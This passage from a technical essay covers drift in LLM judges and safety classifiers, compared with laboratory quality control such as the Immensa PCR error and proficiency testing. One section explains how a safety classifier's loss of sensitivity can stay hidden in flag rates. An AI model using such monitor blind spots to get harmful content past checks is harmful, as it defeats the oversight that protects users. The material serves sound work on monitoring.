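| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

Gemma's shift on the pool could be zero, since its 95% interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. A team with only the anchors would have overestimated the shift.

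The new Qwen and Gemma judges were better than the old ones at distinguishing clean proposals from flawed ones. Of the six judges, Gemma 4 agreed most with the human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A replacement can therefore be a better judge and still produce scores that can't be compared with the old ones. But a replacement isn't always better. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests comparing the accuracy of neighbouring judge models among four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax. Only two showed a clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

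Some of the changes in the top 30% are noise. When Zhang and Yang had each judge score the pool a second time, the selection changed by 24% to 29% for the two Qwen judges, even though the versions were the same. Replacing the judge added about 12 percentage points to this change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The 59% for Mistral needs particular caution. With the second scoring, the total change is about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, instead of 59% and 39%. Mistral's figure probably differs mainly because the new judge gave 93% of the pool the same score, so the rule for breaking ties mostly decided which proposals reached the top 30%. Neither figure changes the conclusion that the new judge was useless for selecting proposals.

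### The judge that gave nearly everything the same score

Mistral-Small 3.2 failed when it had to turn its assessment into a number, and ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. The parser found a score in all 252 calls, and the judge wrote a different, specific rationale for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, the judge listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), which its predecessor did not do.

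The new judge was broken, but it would have beaten the old one in a test of repeatability. Its top 30% changed by only 2.7% when it scored the pool again, compared with 38% for the old judge, because the same tie-breaking rule kept picking the same proposals.

Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped. The share of anchors with the most common score fell from 90% to 65%, and separation rose from 0.24 to 0.92. The new judge's scores were still much less spread out than the old judge's. The same rewording hardly affected the spread of the old judge's scores, so a team could have used either prompt for years without noticing a difference until it upgraded the model.

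The problem also depended on the task. When the same two Mistral models scored 48 pieces of Python code, half of which contained a deliberate bug, the newer model gave its most common score to only 31% of them and separated the buggy code from the rest nearly as well as the old one, but it was 0.79 SD more lenient. The Qwen pair showed no clear shift on code, though it had shifted on proposals. A team that uses one model for several grading tasks therefore has to test the replacement on each task.

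### Where recalibration failed

Zhang and Yang also tested whether a team could convert old scores into new ones with a straight line:

new score = γ · old score + δ

The researchers fitted the line on 24 anchors and required in advance that it close at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. They excluded Mistral because there was nothing to calibrate. The line failed the requirement for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, the correction overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the other direction.

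For Gemma, the fitted line was 2.5 times the old score minus 11.67, which turns an old score of 8 into 8.3 but an old score of 4 into −1.7. The average gap grew from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD. The old Gemma judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to determine the slope. Anchors therefore need to cover a wide range of the old judge's scores, and an even mix of good and bad items doesn't guarantee that.

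A more representative sample helped with Qwen. Lines fitted to 40 random proposals from the pool typically closed 76% of the average gap. For Gemma, even with 80 proposals, the lines typically closed only 25%. Recalibration hardly worked for individual proposals. A line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the spread in score changes for either model.

Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, but there were large changes in opposite directions within the pool. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang interpret this as evidence that the new version ranked the proposals differently. The opposite shifts alone don't prove this, because a judge that used more of the scale would produce a similar pattern, which a linear conversion of the old scores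 could reproduce. The failure of the linear conversion fitted to the whole pool is better evidence. The old judge's scores were only weakly related to the reviewers' ratings, and no conversion can separate a good proposal from a bad one if the old judge gave both the same score.

The gaps might also have arisen because the newer models knew more about the proposals' subject matter. The researchers tested this by giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, with a 95% interval that included zero, and lists of irrelevant facts shrank it at least as much. Adding background material to the prompt therefore doesn't seem to keep two judge versions in agreement, although the lists contained few facts about the proposals' defects.

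### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose that a team run a short audit before the new judge scores anything important. Both versions score a set of anchors that includes known good and bad items. With 48 anchors and two scores per version, this takes 192 calls. The team then asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of scores on one value, or separation below 0.30 SD | Withhold the new judge |
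| Has the order changed? | Tau between versions lower than either version's tau with itself | Rescore the items, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | Versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions | Calibrate on the anchors |

The first question has two warning signs because separation alone is unreliable. When the researchers resampled the anchors, separation flagged the broken Mistral judge only 51% of the time, while the share of its scores that fell on a single value was far above the threshold for that sign. About 24 anchors were enough to classify the working judges, as long as the sample was chosen to include both clean and flawed items. With eight anchors picked at random, 62% of samples lacked the items needed to calculate separation.

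The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing most of the data, so they also tested them on two pairs of commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and separated clean from flawed items almost as well. The two versions disagreed on pass or fail for six of the 48 anchors (12.5%), so the audit recommended calibration. If they had disagreed on only four, it would have recommended nothing.

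When both versions then scored 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 SD and the disagreement was 33%. The audit had correctly flagged a change but badly underestimated its size, whereas for Gemma the anchors had overestimated it. Calibration on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19% but did not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because it preserved their order.

The second pair was DeepSeek's V4 Flash and the more capable V4 Pro. The Pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient and separated the anchors better, and the audit again recommended calibration. The researchers didn't check this result on the pool.

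These tests seem to have used only the first and third questions. With single scores from each version, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a tau of 0.85 with each other, and of 0.89 and 0.92 with themselves. By the second rule, the audit should have recommended rescoring instead of going on to calibration. The same applies to the Qwen pair, which Zhang and Yang classify as mainly a moved origin. Almost any real change of model will reduce agreement a little, so the second question needs a margin that reflects how much reordering the team can tolerate. EP26's critical difference sets such a margin for reagent lots.

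The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Three replacements and two commercial pairs are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs. The commercial tests checked the diagnosis but not the benefit of every recommended action. No one has tried the audit on a replacement the researchers didn't choose, or in the field on a switch to a different model family. Such switches may well be harder. When the researchers compared judges from different families on the pool, 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed, and the judges disagreed on up to 59% of pass/fail decisions.

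### Judges with known offsets

Some benchmarks do manage to exchange one judge for another. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, present a benchmark from Meta with 820 difficult reasoning problems. Five LLM judges scored the answers from 53 model configurations, and the researchers estimated how lenient each judge was. After a transformation that spreads out scores near 0 and 1, their model of a score is

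y = a(θ − b) + γ

The ability of the model under test is θ, the problem's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the problem distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The judge's offset, γ, is positive if the judge is more lenient than average. To estimate a model's ability from one judge's scores, a user subtracts that judge's offset from each transformed score.

| Judge | Offset γ | Error in ability without correction | Error with correction |
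|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.56 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.49 | +0.32 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Without the correction, changing the judge from Claude 4.5 Haiku to Gemini 3 Flash would raise a model's estimated ability by 0.71, about the gap between 16th and 5th place on the published leaderboard. With the correction, every model's rank under any single judge was within three places of its rank under all five judges together.

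A single offset works here even though a line failed in the proposal study, probably because the two studies used scores differently. *GIM* ranks models by their results on hundreds of problems, so disagreements between judges about individual answers largely cancel out. They don't cancel out when choosing the best 30% of proposals, because that depends on individual scores. *GIM*'s judges also had a reference answer and, for most problems, a list of narrow criteria, which left less room for reweighting. Even so, they agreed less about whether an answer met constraints such as an exact word count (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.68) than about quantitative reasoning (0.87).

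An offset will fail if a judge is lenient on some kinds of answers and harsh on others, and a team then compares models that give different kinds of answers. It would be equally useless for a judge like Mistral-Small 3.2. It also can't correct errors that all five judges share, since the study had no human scores to compare them with.

For a team replacing its judge, the most important exception is that the offsets apply only to the five judges in the study, a limit that Patel and colleagues call a "hard boundary". A new version counts as a new judge and may not resemble its predecessor. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was the second strictest. The gap between these two Google models is more than three quarters of the full range. Applying the old version's offset to the new one would be worse than applying none, because it would correct scores in the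 wrong direction.

### When the provider retires the judge

A team can avoid unplanned changes by pinning its judge, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of a general name. But a pinned version of a hosted model is available only until the provider retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after it is retired. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and retired it on November 30. The same page lists the loss of models for comparative studies as one downside of retiring them.

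OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, the judge in Yorke's Arena-Hard experiments, on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, although the page announcing the shutdown sets a minimum of six months for generally available models. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Benchmark scores from that model won't be comparable with the published ones until somebody has scored the same answers with both models. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation tools, including their graders, to close on November 30, 2026, so some teams have had to move their whole grading setup as well as replace the model.

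The replacement judge may not accept the old judge's settings. Anthropic removed the temperature parameter from the API version dated October 21, 2026, and its newer models already rejected non-default values. A team that had used temperature zero to reduce noise will have to measure the new judge's noise from scratch.

Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before the old model is retired. For a judge, this means running both versions in parallel on the same outputs, and EP26 can be used to decide how many outputs to test. Suppose a team can tolerate an average shift of 2 points out of 100, and the SD of the score changes for individual outputs is 10. With a rejection limit of 0.6 times the tolerance, or 1.2 points, the team needs about 260 outputs to have a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point shift. If the true average hasn't changed, the new judge will still fail about 5%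 of the time. The team should spread the calls over several days because results may also vary between runs, as they did in the reagent test that needed 114 samples.

The same run can serve as the commutability test for the anchors if the outputs are a random sample of live traffic and both versions also score the anchors. Each version should score everything twice so the team can tell how much of the reordering comes from the new judge and how much from ordinary noise. The team has to do all of this before the retirement date because it can't run the old judge afterwards.

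The retirement date also limits what the team can do about a bad result. Two of the audit's remedies, withholding the new judge and keeping the old one, only delay the switch if the old model is about to be retired. The team can reword the prompt, which partly fixed the problem with Mistral-Small 3.2, or try a judge from another family, though this will probably cause a larger break. If the new judge is sound but orders items differently, the team can have it score a sample of last year's stored outputs, so that the whole trend comes from one judge.

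A team that wants to avoid forced replacements can keep its own copy of an open-weight judge, as Zhang and Yang did. It has to run the model itself, however, and the judge will gradually fall behind the systems it grades. A reasonable compromise is to use a hosted model for daily grading and a stored open-weight judge as a permanent second reference. If the two disagree more after an upgrade, the team knows the hosted judge has changed, because the stored one stays the same.

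## The Wolverhampton COVID-19 laboratory: finding an error from the pattern of results

On September 2, 2021, a private company called Immensa began processing COVID-19 tests at its Wolverhampton laboratory under a second contract for NHS Test and Trace, the British government's testing programme. These were PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. A sample counts as positive if the amount exceeds a threshold, and staff had set the threshold incorrectly. By October 12, when the government suspended the work, the laboratory had processed about 417,000 tests under this contract and wrongly reported roughly 39,000 of them as negative.

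The fault was discovered because the results, taken together, didn't make sense. No control sample had exposed it. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which absorbed Test and Trace that October, explains how the fault was found in its *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* (2022).

UKHSA estimated the number of errors by working out how many positives to expect from the kinds of samples the laboratory received, which came from care homes, workplaces, and walk-in and drive-in centres. It expected 52,000 positives and the laboratory had reported 9,000, so its first estimate was 43,000 errors. The revised estimate of 39,000 means the laboratory missed about four in five of the infections that other laboratories would have found.

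Immensa had checked its test a week before the second contract began. In a report dated August 26, it compared the results with those from two other sources and found that the test had identified every positive and given no false positives. The investigators couldn't tell whether this check was too easy to reveal a misplaced threshold or whether somebody changed the threshold afterwards.

### Five weeks of warnings

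Many people in England who tested positive on a rapid test at home or at school then took a PCR test to confirm the result. From early September, an unusually large number of these PCR tests came back negative.

| Date (2021) | Warning or response |
|---|---|
| September 8 | Health officials in Bristol record that 60 of 62 people with positive rapid tests at one school had negative PCR results |
| September 13 | The local authority in Swindon reports the same problem |
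| September 22 | Staff at a test site in Weston-super-Mare write that their share of positives has dropped since their samples started going to Wolverhampton |
| September 24 | Test and Trace advises that PCR is the "gold standard" and that people should act on the PCR result |
| September 30 | A review of 11 people tested at Wolverhampton finds seven with a positive rapid test and a negative PCR; two of the seven had a later positive PCR from another laboratory |
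| October 7 | Epidemiologists show that the conflicting results are concentrated in certain regions, especially the South West |
| October 8 | Senior staff ask for the share of positives at each laboratory |
| October 12 | Staff see that Wolverhampton's share is exceptionally low, and UKHSA suspends testing there |

The answer came four days after somebody asked for the right comparison. The laboratory produced an average of about 950 wrong results a day, so acting on the message from Weston-super-Mare would have prevented roughly 19,000 of them.

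An internal review blamed the delay mainly on a "steadfast assumption" that the laboratories and PCR tests could not be at fault. The assumption had some basis, because rapid tests are much less sensitive than PCR tests. Bird (2022), in *Study‐design in pandemics*, describes a Liverpool trial in which one brand of rapid test detected only 28 of 70 infected people without symptoms. But the same test rarely gave a false positive, so its poor sensitivity couldn't explain the conflicting results in September.

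False positives can still make up a large share of all positives when infection is rare. In March 2021, statisticians correctly predicted that half of the positive rapid tests among pupils returning to English schools would be negative on PCR. By September infection was much more common, so false positives should have been a smaller share of positives.

The way the reviews were organised also made the error harder to find. The team in charge typically logged 8,000 issues a month and had no set procedure for problems whose cause was disputed. On September 23, staff in the South West sent the team slides listing three possible causes (the way people took their samples, the rapid tests and the PCR tests), but the team continued to concentrate on the rapid tests. The people who oversaw the laboratories did not join the discussion until around October 7. Privacy concerns also delayed the matching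 of individuals' rapid and PCR results.

People who received a false negative could stop isolating and infect others. Fetzer (2021) compared the 13 most affected areas with a weighted combination of similar areas elsewhere and estimated that each false negative led to 0.6 to 1.6 further infections. Later modelling estimated 6,000 to 34,000 additional infections in the worst-hit parts of the South West. Both estimates depend on what would have happened in those areas without the fault, which nobody can observe.

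### A daily figure that nobody compared with anything

Test and Trace already had the data it needed to find the error. Staff circulated a daily report of each laboratory's share of unusable samples, turnaround time and positivity rate (the share of tests that come back positive), but the accompanying comments covered only the first two. Wolverhampton's positivity rate was below 1% on most days, when its samples should have produced about 12%.

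The staff explained that they didn't monitor daily positivity because it depended on where the samples came from. A laboratory that receives mostly routine tests from care homes will find fewer infections than one that tests people with symptoms. Calculating the expected positivity from each day's mix of samples largely solves this problem. If a laboratory receives 2,000 care-home samples in a day and 8,000 from walk-in centres, and the national rates for these groups are 1% and 15%, it should find about 1,220 positives, or 12.2%. UKHSA later used this kind of calculation to estimate the damage. If the laboratory had done it every morning, it would probably have found the fault within days.

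A chart of Wolverhampton's own results under the new contract would have been less useful, and possibly misleading, because the low rate would have become the baseline. It would then have flagged the jumps to 6.9% on September 11 and as high as 18.9% later in the month, although the results on those days were more like those of other laboratories. The investigation did not establish what caused the jumps.

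Milanesi, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of variants of concern via funnel plots*, looked back at the incident with a chart that compares regions by reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The chart raises an alarm when a region's number is more than 3.09 standard deviations from the national average. The South West had fallen below the lower limit by September 9, and the West Midlands by September 14.

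By September 20 all the regions were back within the limits, although the fault lasted another three weeks. The reproduction number depends on how fast cases grow. When a laboratory starts missing a fixed share of cases, growth appears to slow at first, but reported cases then grow at the true rate again from a lower level. When the laboratory closed and the missing cases reappeared, the chart showed an outbreak that wasn't real. One caption dates the first alarm to late August, before the second contract started, so at least part of the signal may have had another cause.

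A team that compares each week's grader scores only with those from the last few weeks has the same problem, because a lasting shift soon becomes part of the baseline.

Test samples containing little virus might also have exposed the threshold. *Nationwide quality assurance of high-throughput diagnostic molecular testing during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes how Belgium's national reference centre hid such samples among the normal ones at the country's large COVID-19 laboratories. The laboratories missed 2.8% of the weak positives and 0.8% of the stronger ones. After a failure, they repeated the affected run.

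*Improvements to UKHSA's systems and processes implemented since the Immensa incident* (UKHSA, 2022) lists the agency's own changes. Staff now check laboratory performance by region every day, and a report covering all types of test helps them spot unexplained differences in positivity across the country. The teams that oversee laboratories and investigate incidents also work more closely together, and investigators record the reasons for their decisions.

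### Averages of patients' results

Watching positivity is a form of patient-based quality control. Hoffmann and Waid introduced a version for numerical tests in 1965, called the "average of normals". The laboratory averages the results that fall within the normal range and investigates if the average moves too far. According to Gruber and colleagues, patient-based quality control costs less than using control samples and doesn't depend on those samples being commutable, meaning that they behave like patient samples in the test. In the Nanjing creatinine error, the daily median of patient results jumped while the control results barely moved.

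Modern laboratories usually calculate a moving average. *Patient-based quality control for glucometers* describes the procedure for blood sugar. Software averages the latest results, for example the latest 25, and each new result replaces the oldest. The number of results averaged is called the block size. An alarm sounds if the average crosses a control limit.

A few very ill patients can distort such an average, so laboratories often ignore results beyond a truncation limit. However, truncation can hide part of a fault. Suppose five results are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the truncation limit is 110. If a fault adds 20 to each, the highest becomes 120 and is excluded, so the average rises by only 15. The median of all five results rises by the full 20, and extreme values hardly affect it, so it is a good alternative.

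The main limitation is the variation between patients. If their results have a standard deviation s, the average of N results has a standard deviation of s/√N, assuming the results are independent. With control limits at 3 of these standard deviations, a shift of size δ has an even chance of crossing the limit once the block contains

N = (3s/δ)²

shifted results. The potassium control in the Shengzhou example had an SD of 0.04 millimoles per litre. If potassium varies between patients with an SD of 0.4, detecting a shift of 0.04 takes about 900 patients. Nine control measurements would do the same job, because the control's true value doesn't vary. A shift of 0.2 takes only 36 patients. Patient averages therefore work best for tests on which people differ little and for faults that are large.

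A bigger block detects smaller shifts, but more patients receive wrong results before it fills. Published block sizes vary widely. *Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution* uses blocks of 15, while *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* uses 100. Control limits don't transfer well between hospitals. The glucometer study started with published limits of 5.1 and 6.85 millimoles per litre and changed them to 5.4 and 8.6 to reduce false alarms and detect errors better.

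For tests with a yes-or-no answer, a laboratory can track the share of positives instead. *A study of the moving rate of positive results* does this for procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection. *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faulty batch of reagent for a thyroid antibody test at a hospital in Beijing. The fault showed up in the daily positivity rate but not in the control samples.

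Teams can use the same methods on live traffic without human labels. If an LLM judge's scores have an SD of 15 points across outputs, a 2-point shift has an even chance of crossing the limit after about 500 outputs, which many products generate in minutes. Finding out what caused the shift is harder.

### Flag rates on live traffic

A safety classifier's flag rate, the share of items it labels harmful, corresponds to a laboratory's positivity rate. It depends on the share of incoming items that are harmful, the classifier's sensitivity (the share of harmful items it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless items it does not flag).

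A hypothetical classifier checks 100,000 items a day, of which 1% are harmful, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The table shows what happens if either sensitivity or specificity falls while the traffic stays the same.

| Classifier | Harmful items flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless items flagged (of 99,000) | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 990 | 1.89% |
| Specificity falls to 98% | 900 | 1,980 | 2.88% |
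| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 600 | 990 | 1.59% |

In the second row, the team would see about 50% more flags and might conclude that misuse was rising. The case in the third row is more dangerous because the classifier misses four times as many harmful items as before, yet the falling flag rate looks like an improvement. If sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity to 98.7% at the same time, the flag rate would stay at 1.89% and the chart would not show either change.

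A loss of sensitivity is also harder to detect statistically than a loss of specificity. With 3 SD limits, the drop in specificity has an even chance of raising an alarm after about 1,700 items, while the drop in sensitivity needs about 18,500, even though it is 30 times larger in percentage points. Only 1% of the traffic is harmful, so most changes in how the classifier treats harmful items are hard to see among the false alarms. If only 0.1% of items were harmful, the same loss of sensitivity would lower the flag rate from 1.09% to 1.06%. At Wolverhampton, by contrast, about 12% of the samples should have been positive, so losing most of them obviously lowered the positive rate.

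### Correcting the flag rate for errors

If a team knows its classifier's error rates, it can estimate how much of the traffic is really harmful:

share harmful = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. For the normal classifier, it gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 ÷ 0.89 = 1%.

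The formula gives an accurate estimate only if the error rates entered into it are accurate. If specificity falls to 98% but the team still uses 99%, the estimate is 2.1%, and harmful traffic seems to have doubled. If sensitivity falls to 60% but the team still uses 90%, the estimate is 0.66%. The corrected rate looks more trustworthy than the raw flag rate, but drift still affects it.

Even current error rates may be too imprecise. A team with 200 harmless anchor items would expect its classifier to flag two of them. If by chance it flagged none, the estimated share of harmful traffic would be 2.1%, and if it flagged four, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 9,900 harmless items, and they have to resemble the live traffic.

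A team can have people label a random sample of current traffic instead of relying on stored error rates. It then adds the average difference between the labels (human minus classifier) to the classifier's overall flag rate. Two 2026 papers use similar corrections. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* uses fresh human labels, and *Who Drifted* uses a stronger judge.

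For rare harms, the simplest version of this correction can give a worse estimate than ignoring the classifier and counting the harmful items in the sample. The normal classifier above misclassifies about 1.09% of items, while only 1% are harmful, so the differences between its flags and the human labels vary slightly more than the human labels do. Giving the classifier's flags a little under half their full weight solves the problem, and the team then needs about 42% fewer labels than it would without the classifier.

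Having people review some of the flagged items takes even less work. Normally about 48 of every 100 flagged items are harmful. When the flag rate rises to 2.88%, that number will be only 31 if the cause is a fall in specificity, but 66 if the cause is growth in harmful traffic to 2.1%. Labeling 100 flagged items is enough to tell these two causes apart.

This doesn't work when the flag rate falls. About 38 of every 100 flagged items will be harmful whether the classifier has lost sensitivity or harmful traffic has fallen to 0.66%. The two cases differ in the items the classifier didn't flag, of which 0.41% are harmful if it has lost sensitivity and 0.07% if harmful traffic has fallen. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain about four harmful ones in the first case and about one in the second, so the team would have to label several thousand to be confident which had happened.

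### Disagreement between two tests

In England, rapid tests provided the evidence that was missing from the PCR results. Bird reports that 8.3% of positive home tests were followed by a negative PCR in the week before Immensa's second contract started. The share rose to 12.6% in mid-September and 17.7% in the first week of October, then fell to 8.1% after the suspension. With tens of thousands of pairs of tests each week, the standard error of a difference between two weeks was about 0.2 percentage points, but Bird warns that other factors, such as the brand of rapid test, also affected the figures.

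The national figures understated the local problem. Bird calculates that if the affected areas supplied 10% of the pairs, a national rise from 8% to 12% would mean their own rate had risen to nearly 50%. If they supplied 30%, their rate would have risen to 21%.

A less accurate test can therefore check a better one if its positives are reliable. For a safety classifier, this could be a second grader that misses many harmful items but rarely flags a harmless one. Suppose it catches half of the harmful items in the earlier example and wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000. It flags about 600 items a day, and the main classifier normally passes 25% of them. If the main classifier's sensitivity falls to 60%, that share rises to 50%, which is a much clearer signal than the drop in its flag rate from 1.89% to 1.59%. If harmful traffic had instead fallen to 0.66%, the share would rise only to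 31%.

These figures assume that the two graders make independent mistakes. In practice, both may make mistakes on the same difficult texts, which weakens the signal. Two graders built on the same model could also change together and continue to agree, so the second grader should use a different model.

When two graders disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Test and Trace assumed it knew which test was wrong, and lost weeks. It could have sorted the conflicting pairs of results by laboratory and by batch of rapid tests. A bad batch would have caused conflicts at every laboratory that received samples from people who used it, while a fault in one laboratory would have affected only the samples sent there. A team with two graders can sort disagreements by model version, prompt and server in the same way, and have people label a few dozen of them.

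### When the users or the models change

Patient averages also move when the mix of patients changes. CAP Today notes that hospitals see more abnormal averages in the evenings and at weekends, including high glucose and low sodium. It predicts that as analysers improve, an odd average in a hospital will more often reflect the mix of patients than a fault. The method works better at large reference laboratories, where samples from many places arrive in a more random order.

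*An Automated Dashboard to Improve Laboratory COVID-19 Diagnostics Management* lists other reasons positivity can change without a laboratory error, such as a new way of taking samples, a shift from children to elderly patients, or the arrival of new facilities. The dashboard lets staff break the rate down by instrument and by the organisation that requested the test. If one instrument's rate rises while others that receive similar samples stay steady, the instrument is the likely cause.

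Live AI traffic probably changes more abruptly. A new chatbot may refuse more requests, a marketing campaign may bring in users who write in another language, and a popular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) can increase harmful traffic overnight. A team can reduce the confusion by calculating an expected flag rate from the current mix of languages, user groups and source models, as UKHSA did with its types of test site. This can't account for changes within a group, such as existing users starting to ask riskier questions.

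A better comparison is between groups of machines that serve the same classifier. If the provider assigns requests to the groups at random, each group should have nearly the same flag rate, whatever the users are doing. A fault in one group would stand out, much as Wolverhampton did once staff compared it with the other laboratories. To detect a change that affects every machine at once, the team has to re-score stored items.

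## Proficiency testing: the same samples sent to many laboratories

A laboratory can pass all its own checks and still disagree with other laboratories about the same blood sample. For a survey published in 1947, William Belk and F. William Sunderman sent samples of known composition to hospital laboratories in Pennsylvania for common tests such as blood glucose. Unsatisfactory results outnumbered satisfactory ones.

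Sunderman soon set up a service that regularly sent test samples to subscribing laboratories, and professional bodies built larger programmes. This practice is called proficiency testing, or external quality assessment in many countries. In 1967 Congress made it compulsory for American laboratories that worked across state lines, and a 1988 law extended the requirement to most laboratories that test human samples.

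### How a round works

The organiser prepares one large batch of material, often pooled human serum with substances added, and divides it into vials. The organiser then tests some of the vials to confirm that they are alike and will stay stable during shipping. Each laboratory measures its vials and reports the results by a deadline.

The organiser then needs an assigned value, the figure that counts as correct. The best source is a reference method, a very accurate procedure that is usually too slow and expensive for routine work. Many substances have no reference method, so the organiser uses the results of a few expert laboratories or the participants' consensus. Consensus costs nothing extra, but it is wrong if most participants make the same error.

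Many programmes convert each result x into a z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable for the test. If the assigned value for potassium is 4.00 millimoles per litre and σ is 0.10, a laboratory that reports 4.25 has a z-score of 2.5. By the usual convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and a score beyond 3 requires action. The organiser can base σ on the accuracy that doctors need or on the scatter in earlier rounds. The scatter is easier to calculate, but if every laboratory is imprecise, σ will be large and nearly all of them will pass.

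American rules set fixed limits for most tests. Since January 2025, a potassium result has had to fall within 0.3 millimoles per litre of the assigned value; the old limit was 0.5. Laboratories receive at least five samples three times a year and need four correct results out of five for most tests, or all five for blood typing.

A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, has performed "unsuccessfully". The first time this happens, the regulator may order just training or technical help. It can also suspend the laboratory's permission to run the test or cancel Medicare payment for it, usually for at least six months. The laboratory must then pass two consecutive rounds to be reinstated.

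These rules catch bad laboratories more reliably than mediocre ones. If each of a laboratory's results has a one in five chance of falling outside the limits, independently of the others, the laboratory still passes 74% of rounds. Its chance of failing at least two out of three rounds is about 17%.

### What a round adds to internal controls

Proficiency testing can reveal an error that was already present when the laboratory set its control limits. Suppose an analyser was reading potassium 5% too high at that point. A control sample that contains 4.00 reads 4.20, so the laboratory centres its chart on 4.20, and the chart shows no problem for years. In a proficiency testing round, the analyser would report 4.20 for a sample with an assigned value of 4.00.

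An automated grader can have this problem even if its anchor items have human labels, because those labels usually come from the team that wrote the judge's prompt. If the team misunderstands what counts as a privacy violation, its labels and its judge may agree perfectly, and only outside raters would notice the mistake.

Rounds are much less useful for detecting drift because they come about four months apart. The Nanjing laboratory scored full marks for creatinine in September 2017 and started using its faulty reagent lot in November. A fault that begins just after one round can go unnoticed until the next. Under the American rules, two failures count as unsuccessful performance, and such a fault may take about eight months to produce both.

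### An error too small for the comparison

National measurement institutes run similar comparisons for the instruments that others rely on. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (Giblin, Fletcher and Porter, 2025) describes an error that one of these comparisons could not have found. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, measures reference resistors for calibration companies. From 2002 to 2015, its values for resistors of 100 million and 1 billion ohms were typically wrong by 0.5 to 1 part per million (ppm).

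NPL compared each resistor with a 10-million-ohm standard, and the error arose because the wires and switches on the standard's side of the circuit added 5 to 10 ohms. The equipment recorded a voltage that could correct for this, but the analysis software didn't use it properly. For the 100-million-ohm resistors, the error was larger than the 0.4 ppm uncertainty NPL quoted to customers.

In 2006 NPL and 20 other laboratories measured the same 1-billion-ohm resistors. NPL's result agreed with the others within the comparison's uncertainty of about 4 ppm at the 95% level. That corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 2 ppm, so an error of 0.7 ppm would have given a z-score of about 0.35.

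NPL's own measurements were unusually scattered that time, but better ones wouldn't have helped, because a laboratory can't check itself to within 1 ppm against references that are uncertain by about 4 ppm or more. The five most precise of the other participants reported uncertainties of 3.8 to 6.7 ppm, and most reported about 10 ppm or more.

The error came to light in early 2015, when PTB, the German institute, sent NPL a new, very stable current amplifier to test whether the device could survive transport. NPL's values for both of the amplifier's channels were about 1.5 ppm lower than PTB's. It seemed implausible that both channels had shifted on the way to Britain and shifted back on the way home, so NPL investigated its own equipment and found the error within days.

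Giblin and colleagues conclude that a laboratory with a newly improved method should consider a quick comparison with one equally precise partner. They also regret ignoring occasional measurements that were off by more than 10 ppm. When these occurred, staff reset the equipment and started again. Dirty switch contacts had made the extra resistance much larger, and investigating any of these readings could have revealed the mistake years earlier.

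NPL was able to correct all 93 affected calibrations because it had kept the raw data and the fault was in the analysis. A team could correct scores extracted by a faulty parser in the same way if it had stored the judge's full responses as well as the scores.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The nearest thing to proficiency testing in AI is a series of joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with a pilot on a single model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

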